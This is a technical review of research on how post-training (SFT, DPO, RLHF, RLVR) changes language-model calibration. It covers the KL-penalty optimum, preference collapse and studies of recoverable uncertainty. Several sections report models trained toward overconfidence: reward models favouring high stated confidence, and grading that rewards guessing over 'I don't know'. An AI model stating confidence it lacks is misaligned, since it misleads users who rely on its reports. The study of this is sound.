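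Nakkiran and colleagues got a different result for SFT. They compared the base model Mistral-7B with two tuned versions, one trained with SFT and the other with SFT and then DPO. They again measured confidence by answer agreement. When the models answered in full sentences, the SFT version's calibration stayed close to the base model's, but the DPO version was badly miscalibrated.

Their theory had suggested this pattern, because it implies that training with a proper loss removes any miscalibration that is easy to fix. SFT keeps the proper loss of pretraining, but DPO's loss isn't proper, so the argument doesn't apply to it. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect calibration after DPO, though it doesn't imply that DPO must do harm. Many of the other tuned models they tested were overconfident, but on GSM8K, tuned models that wrote out their reasoning were underconfident.

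### Why the results for SFT differ

SFT accounts for much of the calibration loss in LLaMA-7B and Olmo 2, but it had little effect on Mistral-7B's calibration. Several differences between the experiments could explain this.

One possible factor is the training data. A proper loss rewards calibration only on the kind of text it is applied to, and a model can keep lowering that loss by memorising examples. LLaMA-7B went through a small set of examples three times, and its calibration got worse with almost every pass. Zhu and colleagues tested a 1.4-billion-parameter base model at different points in its pretraining on a huge and varied collection of text, and found that more training generally improved calibration. SFT could therefore do little harm to calibration when the data is plentiful and varied, but more when the dataset is small and repetitive. That may be why the Mistral SFT model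 did well, but the comparison didn't vary its training data, so we can't be sure.

The format of the answers can also change the measured confidence. Suppose a base model answers a question with the single token "Paris", to which it gives a probability of 0.60. After tuning, it writes "The capital of France is Paris". "Paris" still has a probability of 0.60, but each of the five words before it has a probability of 0.98. The average token probability is now (5 × 0.98 + 0.60) / 6, or about 0.92. The measured confidence has risen by 32 percentage points, though the model is no more certain about the capital of France. Answer agreement wouldn't change, because 60% of sampled answers would still be Paris. Style changes like this could explain some of Olmo 2's error, but not the LLaMA-7B results, which are based on single tokens.

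Measured calibration can depend more on the choice of questions than on the later stages of tuning. The final Olmo 2 model had an ECE of 0.212 on TriviaQA, 0.247 on MMLU, 0.364 on WebQuestions and 0.440 on Natural Questions, all from token probabilities. These values span 0.23, while DPO and RLVR together added only 0.05 on TriviaQA. We therefore can't learn much by comparing one model's calibration after SFT with another's after DPO if they were measured on different datasets. The direction of tuning's effect seems more stable than its size, as calibration changed in broadly the same way on all three tasks used for LLaMA-7B.

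How confidence is measured also matters. DPO harmed Mistral-7B's calibration with confidence measured by answer agreement, but Olmo 2's ECE improved after DPO with confidence measured by semantic entropy, even though both measures rely on sampling many answers. Tan and colleagues had to rescale semantic entropy to lie between 0 and 1. The result isn't a probability of being right, so its ECE depends partly on the rescaling. This makes the Mistral result easier to interpret, though it comes from a single series of models.

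The evidence best supports the claim that repeated SFT on a small, uniform dataset harms the calibration of token probabilities, and that preference training or reinforcement learning can harm it further, by an amount that varies from model to model. It does not show that SFT is harmless in general or that DPO is always harmful.

### Nearly constant confidence

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) extended the GPT-4 test to about twenty open models, including base models, tuned models and reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The models answered more than 25,000 multiple-choice questions from four datasets, ranging from general knowledge to GPQA. Each prompt contained three solved examples, and the model had to reply with a single letter. The researchers rescaled the probabilities of A, B, C and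 D to add up to 1 and used them as the model's confidence in each answer.

Tuning raised ECE in most model families. Many tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter for almost every question, which the researchers call polarisation.

ECE can hide this problem. Suppose a model gives 98% confidence to every answer and is right on 95% of an easy set of questions and 45% of a hard set. Its ECE is a good 0.03 on the easy set and a very poor 0.53 on the hard one, but only its accuracy differs. Its confidence doesn't help to find mistakes in either set. Müller and colleagues therefore show the distribution of confidence values alongside each ECE. They also found much higher ECE on GPQA and mathematics than on MMLU, as we would expect if confidence stays high while the questions get harder.

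They argue that temperature scaling can't repair a polarised model because its confidence no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones at all. That holds if the confidence is exactly constant, but tiny differences near 1 could still rank the answers well. They report AUROC, which would detect such differences, but they didn't use it to judge the models.

Polarisation also affects P(True), in which a model judges whether a proposed answer is true. In a separate experiment with long written answers, many tuned and reasoning models gave probabilities close to 1 whether or not the answer was right. Answer agreement tracked accuracy much better. The experiment left out base models because they couldn't do the task well enough, so it doesn't show how much tuning changed these measures.

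Mistral's tuned models were an exception to the polarisation of option letters. The Mistral-7B version that did poorly after DPO came from outside developers with their own training recipe, so its result is consistent with this exception. Mistral's own reasoning model, Magistral, did become polarised, so the company's base models don't prevent polarisation.

Other reasoning models differed just as much. OpenAI's gpt-oss models were polarised, while Qwen3's reasoning model and the DeepSeek-R1 models kept their probabilities more spread out and were about as well calibrated as base models, sometimes better. Müller and colleagues noticed that the polarised models tended to settle on one option early in their reasoning, while the others went on considering several. They think differences in training are the most likely cause, but the developers haven't disclosed enough about their methods for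 anyone to test this.

### Unequal prompts and missing pairs

Comparing a base model with a tuned model is fair only if the prompt gets both to do the task, and the same prompt can suit one much better than the other. Müller and colleagues tried four prompts and measured the total probability the models put on the four option letters. With the prompt they chose, which included detailed instructions, the tuned models put 99% of their probability on the letters and the base models only 24%. With a plainer prompt without instructions, the base models reached 59% but the tuned models fell to 36%.

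Rescaling hides this difference. If a base model gives the letters 0.14, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, which add up to 0.24, the top option's confidence becomes 0.14 / 0.24, or 58%, even though most of the model's original probability was on something other than an answer. The researchers checked that rescaling was reasonable, but a base model's calibration under these conditions may still differ from its calibration under a prompt that suits it. Giving each model its best prompt wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the models would then differ in both prompt and training.

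Gemma-3-27B shows how much can depend on the setup. In preliminary tests by Müller and colleagues, none of the option letters appeared among the base model's 20 most likely tokens, so they excluded the model. Hu and colleagues tested a base model of the same name and size on MMLU-Pro, where it answered 49.4% of questions correctly with an ECE of 0.04.

Suitable pairs of base and tuned models are also scarce. OpenAI hasn't released base versions of its gpt-oss models for comparison. Even when both versions of a model are public, they don't always match. For example, the Llama comparison pairs the Llama 3.1 base model with a tuned model from the later Llama 3.3 release.

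Versions from every stage of tuning are rarer still. The stage-by-stage results above come from three models with about 7 billion parameters each, all of which went through SFT first. They don't show what DPO or RLHF would do to a base model directly, or whether a gentler SFT stage would leave more calibration for the later stages to remove. To find out, researchers would have to train copies of one base model with different methods on comparable data, then test them all with the same questions, prompts and measures of confidence.

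## Why does tuning make a model overconfident?

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, offered an explanation in a 2023 online discussion of the GPT-4 charts. Suppose a model assigns answer A an 80% chance of being right and answer B a 20% chance. A base model should give A in 80% of its responses and B in the other 20%. A helpful assistant should give A every time, or better still, "probably A", because giving B 20% of the time would lower its accuracy from 80% to 68%.

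A tuned model that always says A has to put nearly all its probability on A. That probability is now just the chance that the model will say A, and no longer an estimate of how likely A is to be right. A reliability diagram would show severe overconfidence, even though the model is giving the best answer it can.

Another participant replied that calibrated output probabilities are still worth having. A tuned model might state sensible probabilities when asked, but the participant would find it reassuring if training directly rewarded calibration, at least on plain yes-or-no questions. They found it odd that RLHF doesn't do this. They saw no reason why the probability of saying "yes" should differ from the probability that "yes" is correct, if correctness is all that makes it a good response.

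Tuning can make a model overconfident because a reward for correct answers is an improper scoring rule, and the model gets the highest expected reward by always giving the answer it considers most likely. Even a reward based only on the facts can therefore push the model towards certainty.

### What the KL penalty leaves behind

Training a model only to maximise reward puts all the probability on the response with the highest reward, even if the reward captures exactly what people want. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this "distribution collapse". The KL penalty is meant to prevent it, and we can calculate how much of the original distribution the penalty preserves.

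For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is an average over the responses $y$ that the model $\pi$ produces:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} \,\right]$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and dividing by the total, $Z$:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

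Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log \pi^*(y) - \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + \beta \log Z$. When we put this into the objective, the reference terms cancel and leave

$$-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z$$

The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible tuned model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives essentially this proof. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO, 2023) builds its method on the same formula, so the result also applies outside reinforcement learning.

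To see what the formula does to calibration, take a group of yes-or-no questions that the model can't tell apart, where "yes" is right in a share $p$ of cases. A calibrated reference model says yes with probability $p$. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, "yes" earns $p$ on average and "no" earns $1-p$. The optimum therefore multiplies the odds of "yes" by $e^{(2p-1)/\beta}$. In terms of log-odds, where $\mathrm{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the tuned probability $q$ satisfies

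$$\mathrm{logit}(q) = \mathrm{logit}(p) + \frac{2p-1}{\beta}$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the log-odds go from 0.85 to 4.85, and the probability from 0.7 to 0.992.

| Share of cases where "yes" is right | Tuned probability, β = 1 | Tuned probability, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.647 | 0.917 |
| 0.7 | 0.777 | 0.992 |
| 0.8 | 0.879 | 0.9994 |
| 0.9 | 0.952 | 0.99996 |

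Although the reward in this example is unbiased, tuning with $\beta = 0.1$ raises the ECE from zero to 0.23 if the four levels from 0.6 to 0.9 are equally common.

The probabilities keep their order because both terms on the right grow with $p$, so AUROC stays the same. But 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 have all moved to within 0.008 of 1, and the preserved order does not guarantee that anyone can spread them out again in practice.

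Tuning is sure to preserve the order of the model's confidence across questions only if the reward depends only on correctness. A learned reward model's scores may also depend on length or tone, so the difference in reward between two answers can be large on one question and small on another. Suppose the reference model gives its answer a probability of 60% on one question and 90% on a second, and this answer's reward exceeds the alternative's by 1.0 on the first and 0.2 on the second. With $\beta = 0.1$, the tuned probabilities are 0.99997 and 0.985, so the answer the reference model was less sure of now has the higher confidence.

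One participant in the 2023 discussion raised a difficulty for Christiano's explanation. After tuning, GPT-4's probabilities between 10% and 40% were much better calibrated than those between 60% and 90%. The KL formula can produce that pattern, though full collapse wouldn't. For a question whose four options have a 35%, 25%, 20% and 20% chance of being right, the formula with $\beta = 0.1$ gives probabilities of 66%, 17%, 8% and 8%. The top option is 31 percentage points too high, while the others are only 8 to 12 points too low. This is a rough match at best, since GPT-4's reward came from a model of people's preferences, not an answer key.

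The formula describes the end point of training, and a real run may stop well before reaching it. Without a KL penalty, as in much RLVR, that end point is complete collapse. Yet Müller and colleagues found that the DeepSeek-R1 models and Qwen3's reasoning model kept fairly well-spread probabilities, so their training must have stopped short of complete collapse.

### Preference collapse

People's preferences are rarely unanimous, and reward training can exaggerate them just as it exaggerates the chance of being right. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows this with the same optimum, at which the tuned model's odds between any two responses are the reference model's odds multiplied by the odds that the reward implies.

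Suppose 60% of people would rather have a chatbot suggest coffee than tea, odds of 1.5 to 1, and the reference model suggests coffee four times as often as tea. With $\beta = 1$ and a reward model that matches people's preferences exactly, the tuned odds are 6 to 1. The tuned model therefore suggests coffee 86% of the time, up from 80% for the reference model, though only 60% of people prefer it. With $\beta = 0.1$, it suggests coffee 99.6% of the time. The researchers call the extreme case "preference collapse", where the minority's preference almost disappears. They also show that replacing the KL penalty with a related measure of distance doesn't remove the bias. Stopping training early reduces it, but the training target is still biased.

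In experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, they sampled two responses to a prompt and found that the reference model often already gave one of them nearly all of the combined probability. They aren't sure why, but one likely reason is length, since every extra token lowers a response's probability.

DPO has a further problem because preference datasets usually contain only one verdict for each pair of responses. The loss for a pair is $-\log \sigma(g)$, where $\sigma(g) = 1/(1+e^{-g})$ and $g$ is $\beta$ times the increase, since the start of training, in the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. If a hundred people judged the same pair and 70 chose the first response, the average loss would be lowest at $\sigma(g) = 0.7$, and training would not push $g$ any higher. With a single verdict, the loss keeps falling as $g$ grows, from 0.313 at $g = 1$ to 0.049 at $g = 3$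 and 0.007 at $g = 5$. With $\beta = 0.1$, reaching $g = 3$ means raising the log-odds by 30, spread over all the tokens in the responses.

Calibration is about correctness, and a 60% preference for coffee doesn't mean that coffee has a 60% chance of being correct. But Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the tuned model puts most of its probability on one option whether or not that option is right. On a mixture of three question sets, four tuned models had ECEs between 0.14 and 0.20.

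The link is plausible, but these figures don't establish it. The researchers deliberately picked poorly calibrated models, and they mention that Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B did decently in their tests. A direct test would vary the amount of preference collapse while keeping the rest of the training the same. The reward formula predicts overconfidence on factual questions without any such carry-over, so high ECE alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

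### Training on what the model already knows

Reward training can't explain the damage that SFT did to LLaMA-7B and Olmo 2, because SFT uses the same proper loss as pretraining. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in the training examples. They asked a model each question several times and sorted the questions into "known" and "unknown" by whether its answers were correct. Then they fine-tuned Llama3-8B on six equal-sized datasets drawn from OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The share of known questions in each dataset ranged from none to all.

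Calibration got worse as the share of known questions rose, on OpenBookQA and two other question sets. Even a dataset with one known question in five harmed calibration more than a dataset with none.

The learning curves suggest that a model becomes overconfident when training keeps raising its confidence after its accuracy has stopped improving. When the model trained only on known questions, its accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but its average confidence kept climbing, passing 85% for right and wrong answers alike. When it trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together, and confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better (an AUROC of 0.85 after 600 steps, compared with 0.77 for known questions).

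SFT's proper loss doesn't prevent this overconfidence, because it encourages calibration only on the training examples, and the known questions were selected because the model gets them right. If its top answer is correct on nearly all of them, the calibrated confidence for that set is close to 100%. Raising the probability of a right answer from 0.70 to 0.99 cuts the loss on it from 0.357 to 0.010 without changing the answer. The model can reduce its loss this way by becoming more confident in whichever answer it already ranks first. It then gives equally high confidence on new questions, where it might be right only 70% of the time. Training on unknown questions counteracts this, because the model's first choice is often wrong and high confidence in it increases the loss.

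Deleting the known questions doesn't always improve calibration. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of them, calibration improved on ARC-Challenge, another set of science questions, but got worse on OpenBookQA. They also cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning on new facts can make a model hallucinate more. All their models had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiments show the effect of further fine-tuning. Known material could well have the same effect when developers first tune a base model, since much of their data covers things the model has already learned, but no one has shown that this explains the results on LLaMA-7B or Olmo 2.

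### Reward models that prefer high confidence

A model can also learn to state high confidence in its answers. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models encourage this. They took responses from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models that pairs a better response with a worse one. They added a line to each response stating a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10 out of 10) or low (0 to 3).

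When the two responses differed only in their numbers, the reward models consistently gave the higher reward to the one with the higher number, whether the responses were good or bad. When the better response had the low number and the worse one had the high number, the reward models gave the higher reward to the worse response much more often than before.

The survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) traces this kind of bias to human raters, who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Leng and colleagues point out that reward models' training data rarely includes prompts that ask for a confidence score, so raters had little chance to reward one. Rater preference therefore can't fully explain overconfident numerical scores, but a preference for a confident tone may have spread to confident numbers.

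The next step was to check whether the bias reaches the tuned model. Leng and colleagues started from an SFT version of Llama3-8B and trained it further with PPO, the algorithm named on GPT-4's chart. One run used ordinary prompts. Another added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. A third used those same prompts with a reward model that the researchers had retrained to prefer low scores on poor responses. These are the results for stated confidence on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when the models answered directly:

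| Version of Llama3-8B | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.93 | 0.589 |
| PPO, ordinary prompts | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.94 | 0.582 |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 1.00 | 0.511 |
| Same prompts, corrected reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.89 | 0.557 |

As before, accuracy plus ECE gives a rough estimate of average confidence. The SFT model was already about 93% confident, and PPO on ordinary prompts barely changed that. Its ECE fell mainly because it got more answers right. But when the biased reward model scored the confidence statements, average confidence rose to nearly 100% and discrimination fell almost to chance. The last two rows differ only in the reward model, so they are the best evidence that the reward model's bias causes the overconfidence.

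The effect could be extreme. When the model from the third row answered GSM8K's math problems without writing out its reasoning, it was right 10.46% of the time and had an ECE of 0.8954. Its accuracy and ECE add up to exactly 1, and its AUROC was 0.5, so it must have stated full confidence in practically every answer, though about nine in ten were wrong.

Experiments by Leng and colleagues support the claim that a biased reward model does serious harm to calibration when training gives it confidence statements to score. They don't clearly support the paper's broader claim that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse than SFT alone. For Llama3-8B, ordinary PPO lowered ECE in nine of twelve comparisons, and for Mistral-7B most differences were tiny.

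### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute overconfidence partly to how developers test their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a chance $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ points on average and abstaining scores none. Guessing is therefore better however small $p$ is, even when the model picks a random date for a birthday it doesn't know.

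Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used evaluations they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer that contains made-up facts. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests will favour models that guess. RLVR encourages guessing more directly, because the reward itself gives no credit for "I don't know".

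They propose telling the model in advance how the grader will treat mistakes. With a confidence target $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering then pays off only when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. With a target of 90%, a mistake costs nine points, so a model that is 80% sure should abstain.

The argument shows the best strategy under a given scoring rule, but it doesn't measure how far real tuning leads models to follow it. It also applies more to abstaining than to hedging. A grader that only looks for the right date will give full marks to "probably 30 September", so it neither penalizes nor rewards hedging a specific answer.

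Models hedge too rarely for their hedges to be much use. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of the wrong answers in its tests carried no hedge. The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%), but the presence of a hedge separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. Some questions left out information the models needed, such as who or what the question was about. When the models answered these anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time, and they stated their assumption or mentioned the gap first in only 27 of 471 answers. These figures fit Kalai and colleagues' account, but they can't show that tuning caused the behaviour, because they include no comparison with base models.

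Developers also face little outside pressure to notice a loss of calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on recent models from nine families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Every report listed results on dozens of benchmarks, but none included calibration.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Reward training with a KL penalty, preference collapse and fine-tuning on known material all concentrate the model's output on fewer answers, which directly affects token probabilities. They should also affect answer agreement, because a model that gives one answer a probability of 99% will repeat it in nearly every sample. Reward training is the most general explanation of the three because it applies even when neither the reward nor the data is flawed.

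Stated confidence works differently, because the number is part of the response. Suppose a model's answer has a 70% chance of being right, and the reward for its stated confidence is 1 minus the Brier score. Writing "70%" gets an average reward of 0.79, and writing "100%" gets 0.70. A model trained on this reward should write "70%" every time. The token probability of "70%" would then be close to 1, but the stated confidence would still be accurate. So the sharpening that Christiano described doesn't by itself inflate stated confidence. Stated confidence depends on which numbers the reward favours, which is how biased reward models inflate it. Grading that rewards guessing mostly affects whether a model answers at all, although RLVR, which uses the same scoring as its reward, also sharpens token probabilities.

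Christiano made a similar distinction in 2023, after another participant read the GPT-4 charts as showing stated confidence. He expected the stated confidence of a model tuned with RLHF to be about as well calibrated as the base model's, or modestly better if the training was careful. The later evidence mostly fits. Olmo 2's stated confidence became better calibrated after SFT, even as its token probabilities became worse calibrated. In the experiments by Leng and colleagues, the calibration of stated confidence improved or worsened depending on the prompts and the reward model.

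The chat format may itself add some overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an experiment in which tuned models were significantly more confident in an answer that appeared as their own output than in the same answer from a user. The question and answer were the same in both cases, so a difference in knowledge can't explain the gap.

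## Is the uncertainty information destroyed or only hidden?

If an overconfident tuned model still ranks right answers above wrong ones, a few answers marked right or wrong are enough to correct its scores, and a base model would only be a convenience. But if it gives exactly 99% both to answers its base model would rate at 90% and to answers its base model would rate at 60%, adjusting the scores can't separate the two groups. The difference might still be present in the tuned model's activations, the numbers its inner layers compute. If not, it has to come from another source, such as the base model.

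### One temperature for an RLHF model

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested this on a version of their base models tuned with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its probabilities looked badly calibrated on three sets of questions, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the calibration on all three.

A single temperature can't add information about which answers are right, so that information must still have been in the tuned model's scores. With two options, a temperature of 2.5 lowers a confidence of 89% to 70%. The KL-penalty formula predicts a similar distortion. With $\beta = 1/3$, it raises confidences of 60%, 70% and 90% to 73%, 89% and 99%, and a temperature of 2.5 brings these back to 60%, 69% and 86%.

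Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature can undo. Even milder tuning may need more than one temperature. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) observe that RLHF shifts calibration by varying amounts. Their method predicts a separate temperature for each token, and they report improvements of 10% to 50% over earlier calibration methods on three benchmarks. The method doesn't use a base model, so the information behind these improvements came from the tuned model.

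### Miscalibrated scores that still rank answers

In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets. They used up to 6,000 questions from each dataset and two wordings of the prompt, which gave almost 600,000 responses. They took the probability of the chosen answer letter as the model's confidence.

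Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones weren't noticeably better calibrated (a correlation of −0.21, which could easily be chance). But the more accurate models were much better at giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, as measured by AUROC, which had a correlation of 0.83 with accuracy.

The researchers then let the models abstain. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two and an abstention scored zero. For each model they used 20 questions with known answers to choose a threshold, and counted every answer with lower confidence as an abstention. These are some of the results, in points per 100 questions:

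| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Score without abstaining | Score with abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 | −112.9 | −2.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 | −24.3 | 10.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 | 7.1 | 15.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 | 1.7 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 | 35.2 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 | 60.0 | 65.2 |

Mixtral and GPT-3.5 Turbo are about equally accurate, but abstaining added 9 points to Mixtral's score and 25 to GPT-3.5 Turbo's. GPT-3.5 Turbo's confidence ranks its answers better. Falcon 7B's large gain means little, because the model could have scored zero by never answering. Abstaining helped strong models much less when the penalty for a mistake was only one point. GPT-4 Turbo's score then rose from 73.3 to 73.6, and Llama 3 70B's didn't change.

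Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts uncertainty information without erasing it. Their results show that a useful amount survives in the better models, but they didn't test the base versions, so Llama 3 8B's AUROC of 0.712 could be close to its value before tuning or well below it. Mixtral may have lost some information, since it answers more questions correctly than Llama 3 8B but is worse at ranking its correct answers above its wrong ones.

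When a model writes out a solution, the working can also contain useful information about uncertainty. Several lines of working often almost determine the final number, so its tokens get probabilities close to 1 even if the working contains a mistake. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested five tuned models on three sets of mathematics problems. Averaging token probabilities over the whole response gave a lower ECE than using the answer tokens alone for every combination of model and dataset, although some of the differences were within the margin of error. Small dips in probability during the working were more common in wrong solutions.

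They also kept a written solution fixed and recomputed the probabilities of its answer several times, switching off random parts of the network each time. The amount of variation helped predict whether the answer was correct, even when the answer stayed the same. To turn such signals into calibrated confidence, they fitted a rising curve that maps confidence to accuracy. Fifty answers marked right or wrong were often enough to fit the curve, but a curve fitted on one dataset or model didn't reliably work on another.

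### Erased, rerouted or rescaled

Information that no longer affects a model's output may still be present inside the model. To find out, researchers need to know what the model originally encoded, which is hard to establish for a model trained on web text. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, therefore built small artificial worlds in which they could calculate the correct beliefs exactly.

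Each world has a hidden state that changes at random and produces a visible symbol at every step. The state has two parts, a task variable and a "nuisance" variable. To predict the symbols as well as possible, a model has to use Bayes' rule to track the probability of every hidden state given the symbols so far. The small models that Li and colleagues pretrained came extremely close to the best possible loss.

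The researchers then tuned the models to choose a symbol at certain points. In the main design, a model earned a reward for choosing a symbol in the class that matched the task variable. Symbols in the same class earned equal rewards, but which of them was more likely to come next depended on the nuisance variable. Tracking that variable was therefore useful in pretraining but did not help the model earn rewards.

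Li and colleagues tested whether the tuned model still represented the nuisance information by training linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of activations. They tested whether the model's choices still depended on that information by comparing pairs of histories that differed only in their nuisance symbols and measuring how much the choice changed. They also measured how much of the variation in the activations the information accounted for. Information is "erased" if the probes can't recover it, "rerouted" if they can but the choices no longer depend on it, and "rescaled" if the probes can recover it and the choices still depend on it, but it accounts for less of the variation.

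In the table, 1 means no change from the pretrained model. The probe results are split between information that helps predict the next symbol and information that helps predict only later ones.

| Tuning | Recoverable, next symbol | Recoverable, later symbols only | Effect on choices | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, β = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Reinforcement learning with β = 0.04, or DPO | 0.98–1.00 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.13–0.18 |
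| Reinforcement learning, no KL penalty | 0.97 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.07–0.10 |
| SFT | 0.96–0.98 | 0.59–0.75 | 0.15–0.22 | 0.03–0.13 |
| SFT, long training with strong weight decay | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Reinforcement learning with β = 0.04, same decay | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.32 |

SFT is the clearest case of rerouting. In one version, the information about the next symbol was 98% as recoverable as before, but its effect on the model's choices fell to 0.15. Reinforcement learning with $\beta = 1$ reached nearly the same reward (0.691, against 0.693 for SFT) and kept the effect at 1.00, so learning the task doesn't require the model to stop using the information.

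The two methods differ in what determines the choice between equally good answers. In SFT, the person or program that writes the examples makes that choice, and here the examples took no account of the nuisance variable. In RL with a KL penalty, the choice depends on the model before tuning (the reference model), because the best tuned model keeps the reference model's odds between any two answers that earn the same reward. Without the penalty, as in much RLVR, the small models settled on one symbol per class almost regardless of the history. With GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the change from settling on one symbol to preserving the odds came at a penalty weight between $\beta = 0.003$ and $\beta = 0.02$.

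Erasing the information about later symbols took much longer training with strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so that weights that don't help reduce the loss fade away. Li and colleagues applied it for 50,000 steps, ten times the normal length of their tuning. Under SFT, the recoverability of this information fell to 0.69 after 10,000 steps, 0.30 after 30,000 and 0.001 at the end. The recoverability of information about the next symbol was still 0.90 at the end.

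Information can take up a smaller share of the variation in a network's activations without being lost. When the researchers shrank the nuisance part of a trained network's activations to a tenth and enlarged the weights applied to it to compensate, the network's behaviour didn't change. But shrunken information is harder to learn from. The researchers froze each model and trained a new linear output layer on a task that needed the nuisance variable. This took 154 to 244 steps for the pretrained models and 233 to 432 after tuning with a KL penalty. After SFT, 2,000 steps weren't enough, even though probes could still recover most of the information.

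Tuning can also move information without erasing it. A probe fitted to the pretrained model failed on models tuned with $\beta = 0.04$, but a newly fitted probe worked. A researcher who tried only the old probe would wrongly conclude that tuning had erased the information. The same problem could affect any method that fits a tool on one model and applies it to the other, though a linear map from the tuned model's activations to the base model's might correct for it.

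### From artificial worlds to language models

Li and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with open language models. First they gave three Qwen base models and their tuned versions long streams of symbols from hidden-state worlds that the models had never seen. Probes recovered the correct beliefs about as well after tuning as before, and the peak share of variance explained changed by at most 0.05. The activations in the later layers did become concentrated in fewer directions, which could easily be mistaken for a loss of information.

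They then tuned two Qwen3 base models with GRPO on a stream of six letters, again rewarding only the class of the chosen letter. With the penalty weight $\beta$ at 0.3 or more, the models returned to their original odds between equally rewarded letters within 1,000 steps. With no penalty, the log-odds grew ten- to twentyfold, and a tenfold increase turns a 60:40 preference into about 98:2. The small models had lost such preferences, but the language models exaggerated them, which raising the temperature can undo. Probes could still recover the nuisance information in every run.

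None of this measures calibration directly. The nuisance variable doesn't affect the reward, whereas the expected reward depends heavily on whether an answer has a 70% or a 90% chance of being right. Tuning might therefore preserve information about correctness better than nuisance information, but Li and colleagues didn't test that. Their language models came from one family and had at most 4 billion parameters, and the streams were artificial.

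*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence about real facts. The paper gave models simple true and false statements, such as which country a city is in, and subtracted the average activations for false statements from those for true ones. A probe can use the resulting "truthfulness direction" to classify new statements. On six sets of statements, a probe built from the Llama-3.1-8B base model classified the tuned model's activations with accuracy ranging from 2.3 percentage points below to 3.8 points above that of the tuned model's own probe.

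The result on true and false statements makes it unlikely that fine-tuning erases all the uncertainty information. It doesn't show that graded confidence survives intact, because sorting statements into true and false is easier than telling a 70% answer from a 90% one. Du and colleagues also tested whether "entropy neurons", which sharpen or soften all of a model's probabilities at once, much like a temperature, cause the change in confidence. The base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons with similar strengths, so these neurons can't explain the change.

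### Asking the tuned model

Users of closed systems often can't see token probabilities, let alone activations, but they can ask the model how sure it is. Tian and colleagues made the best-known case for asking in 2023. On TriviaQA, ChatGPT's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.068, compared with 0.140 for agreement among ten samples. On SciQ, a set of science questions, stated confidence was only slightly better (0.234 against 0.256), but asking for four guesses with a probability for each lowered the ECE to 0.065.

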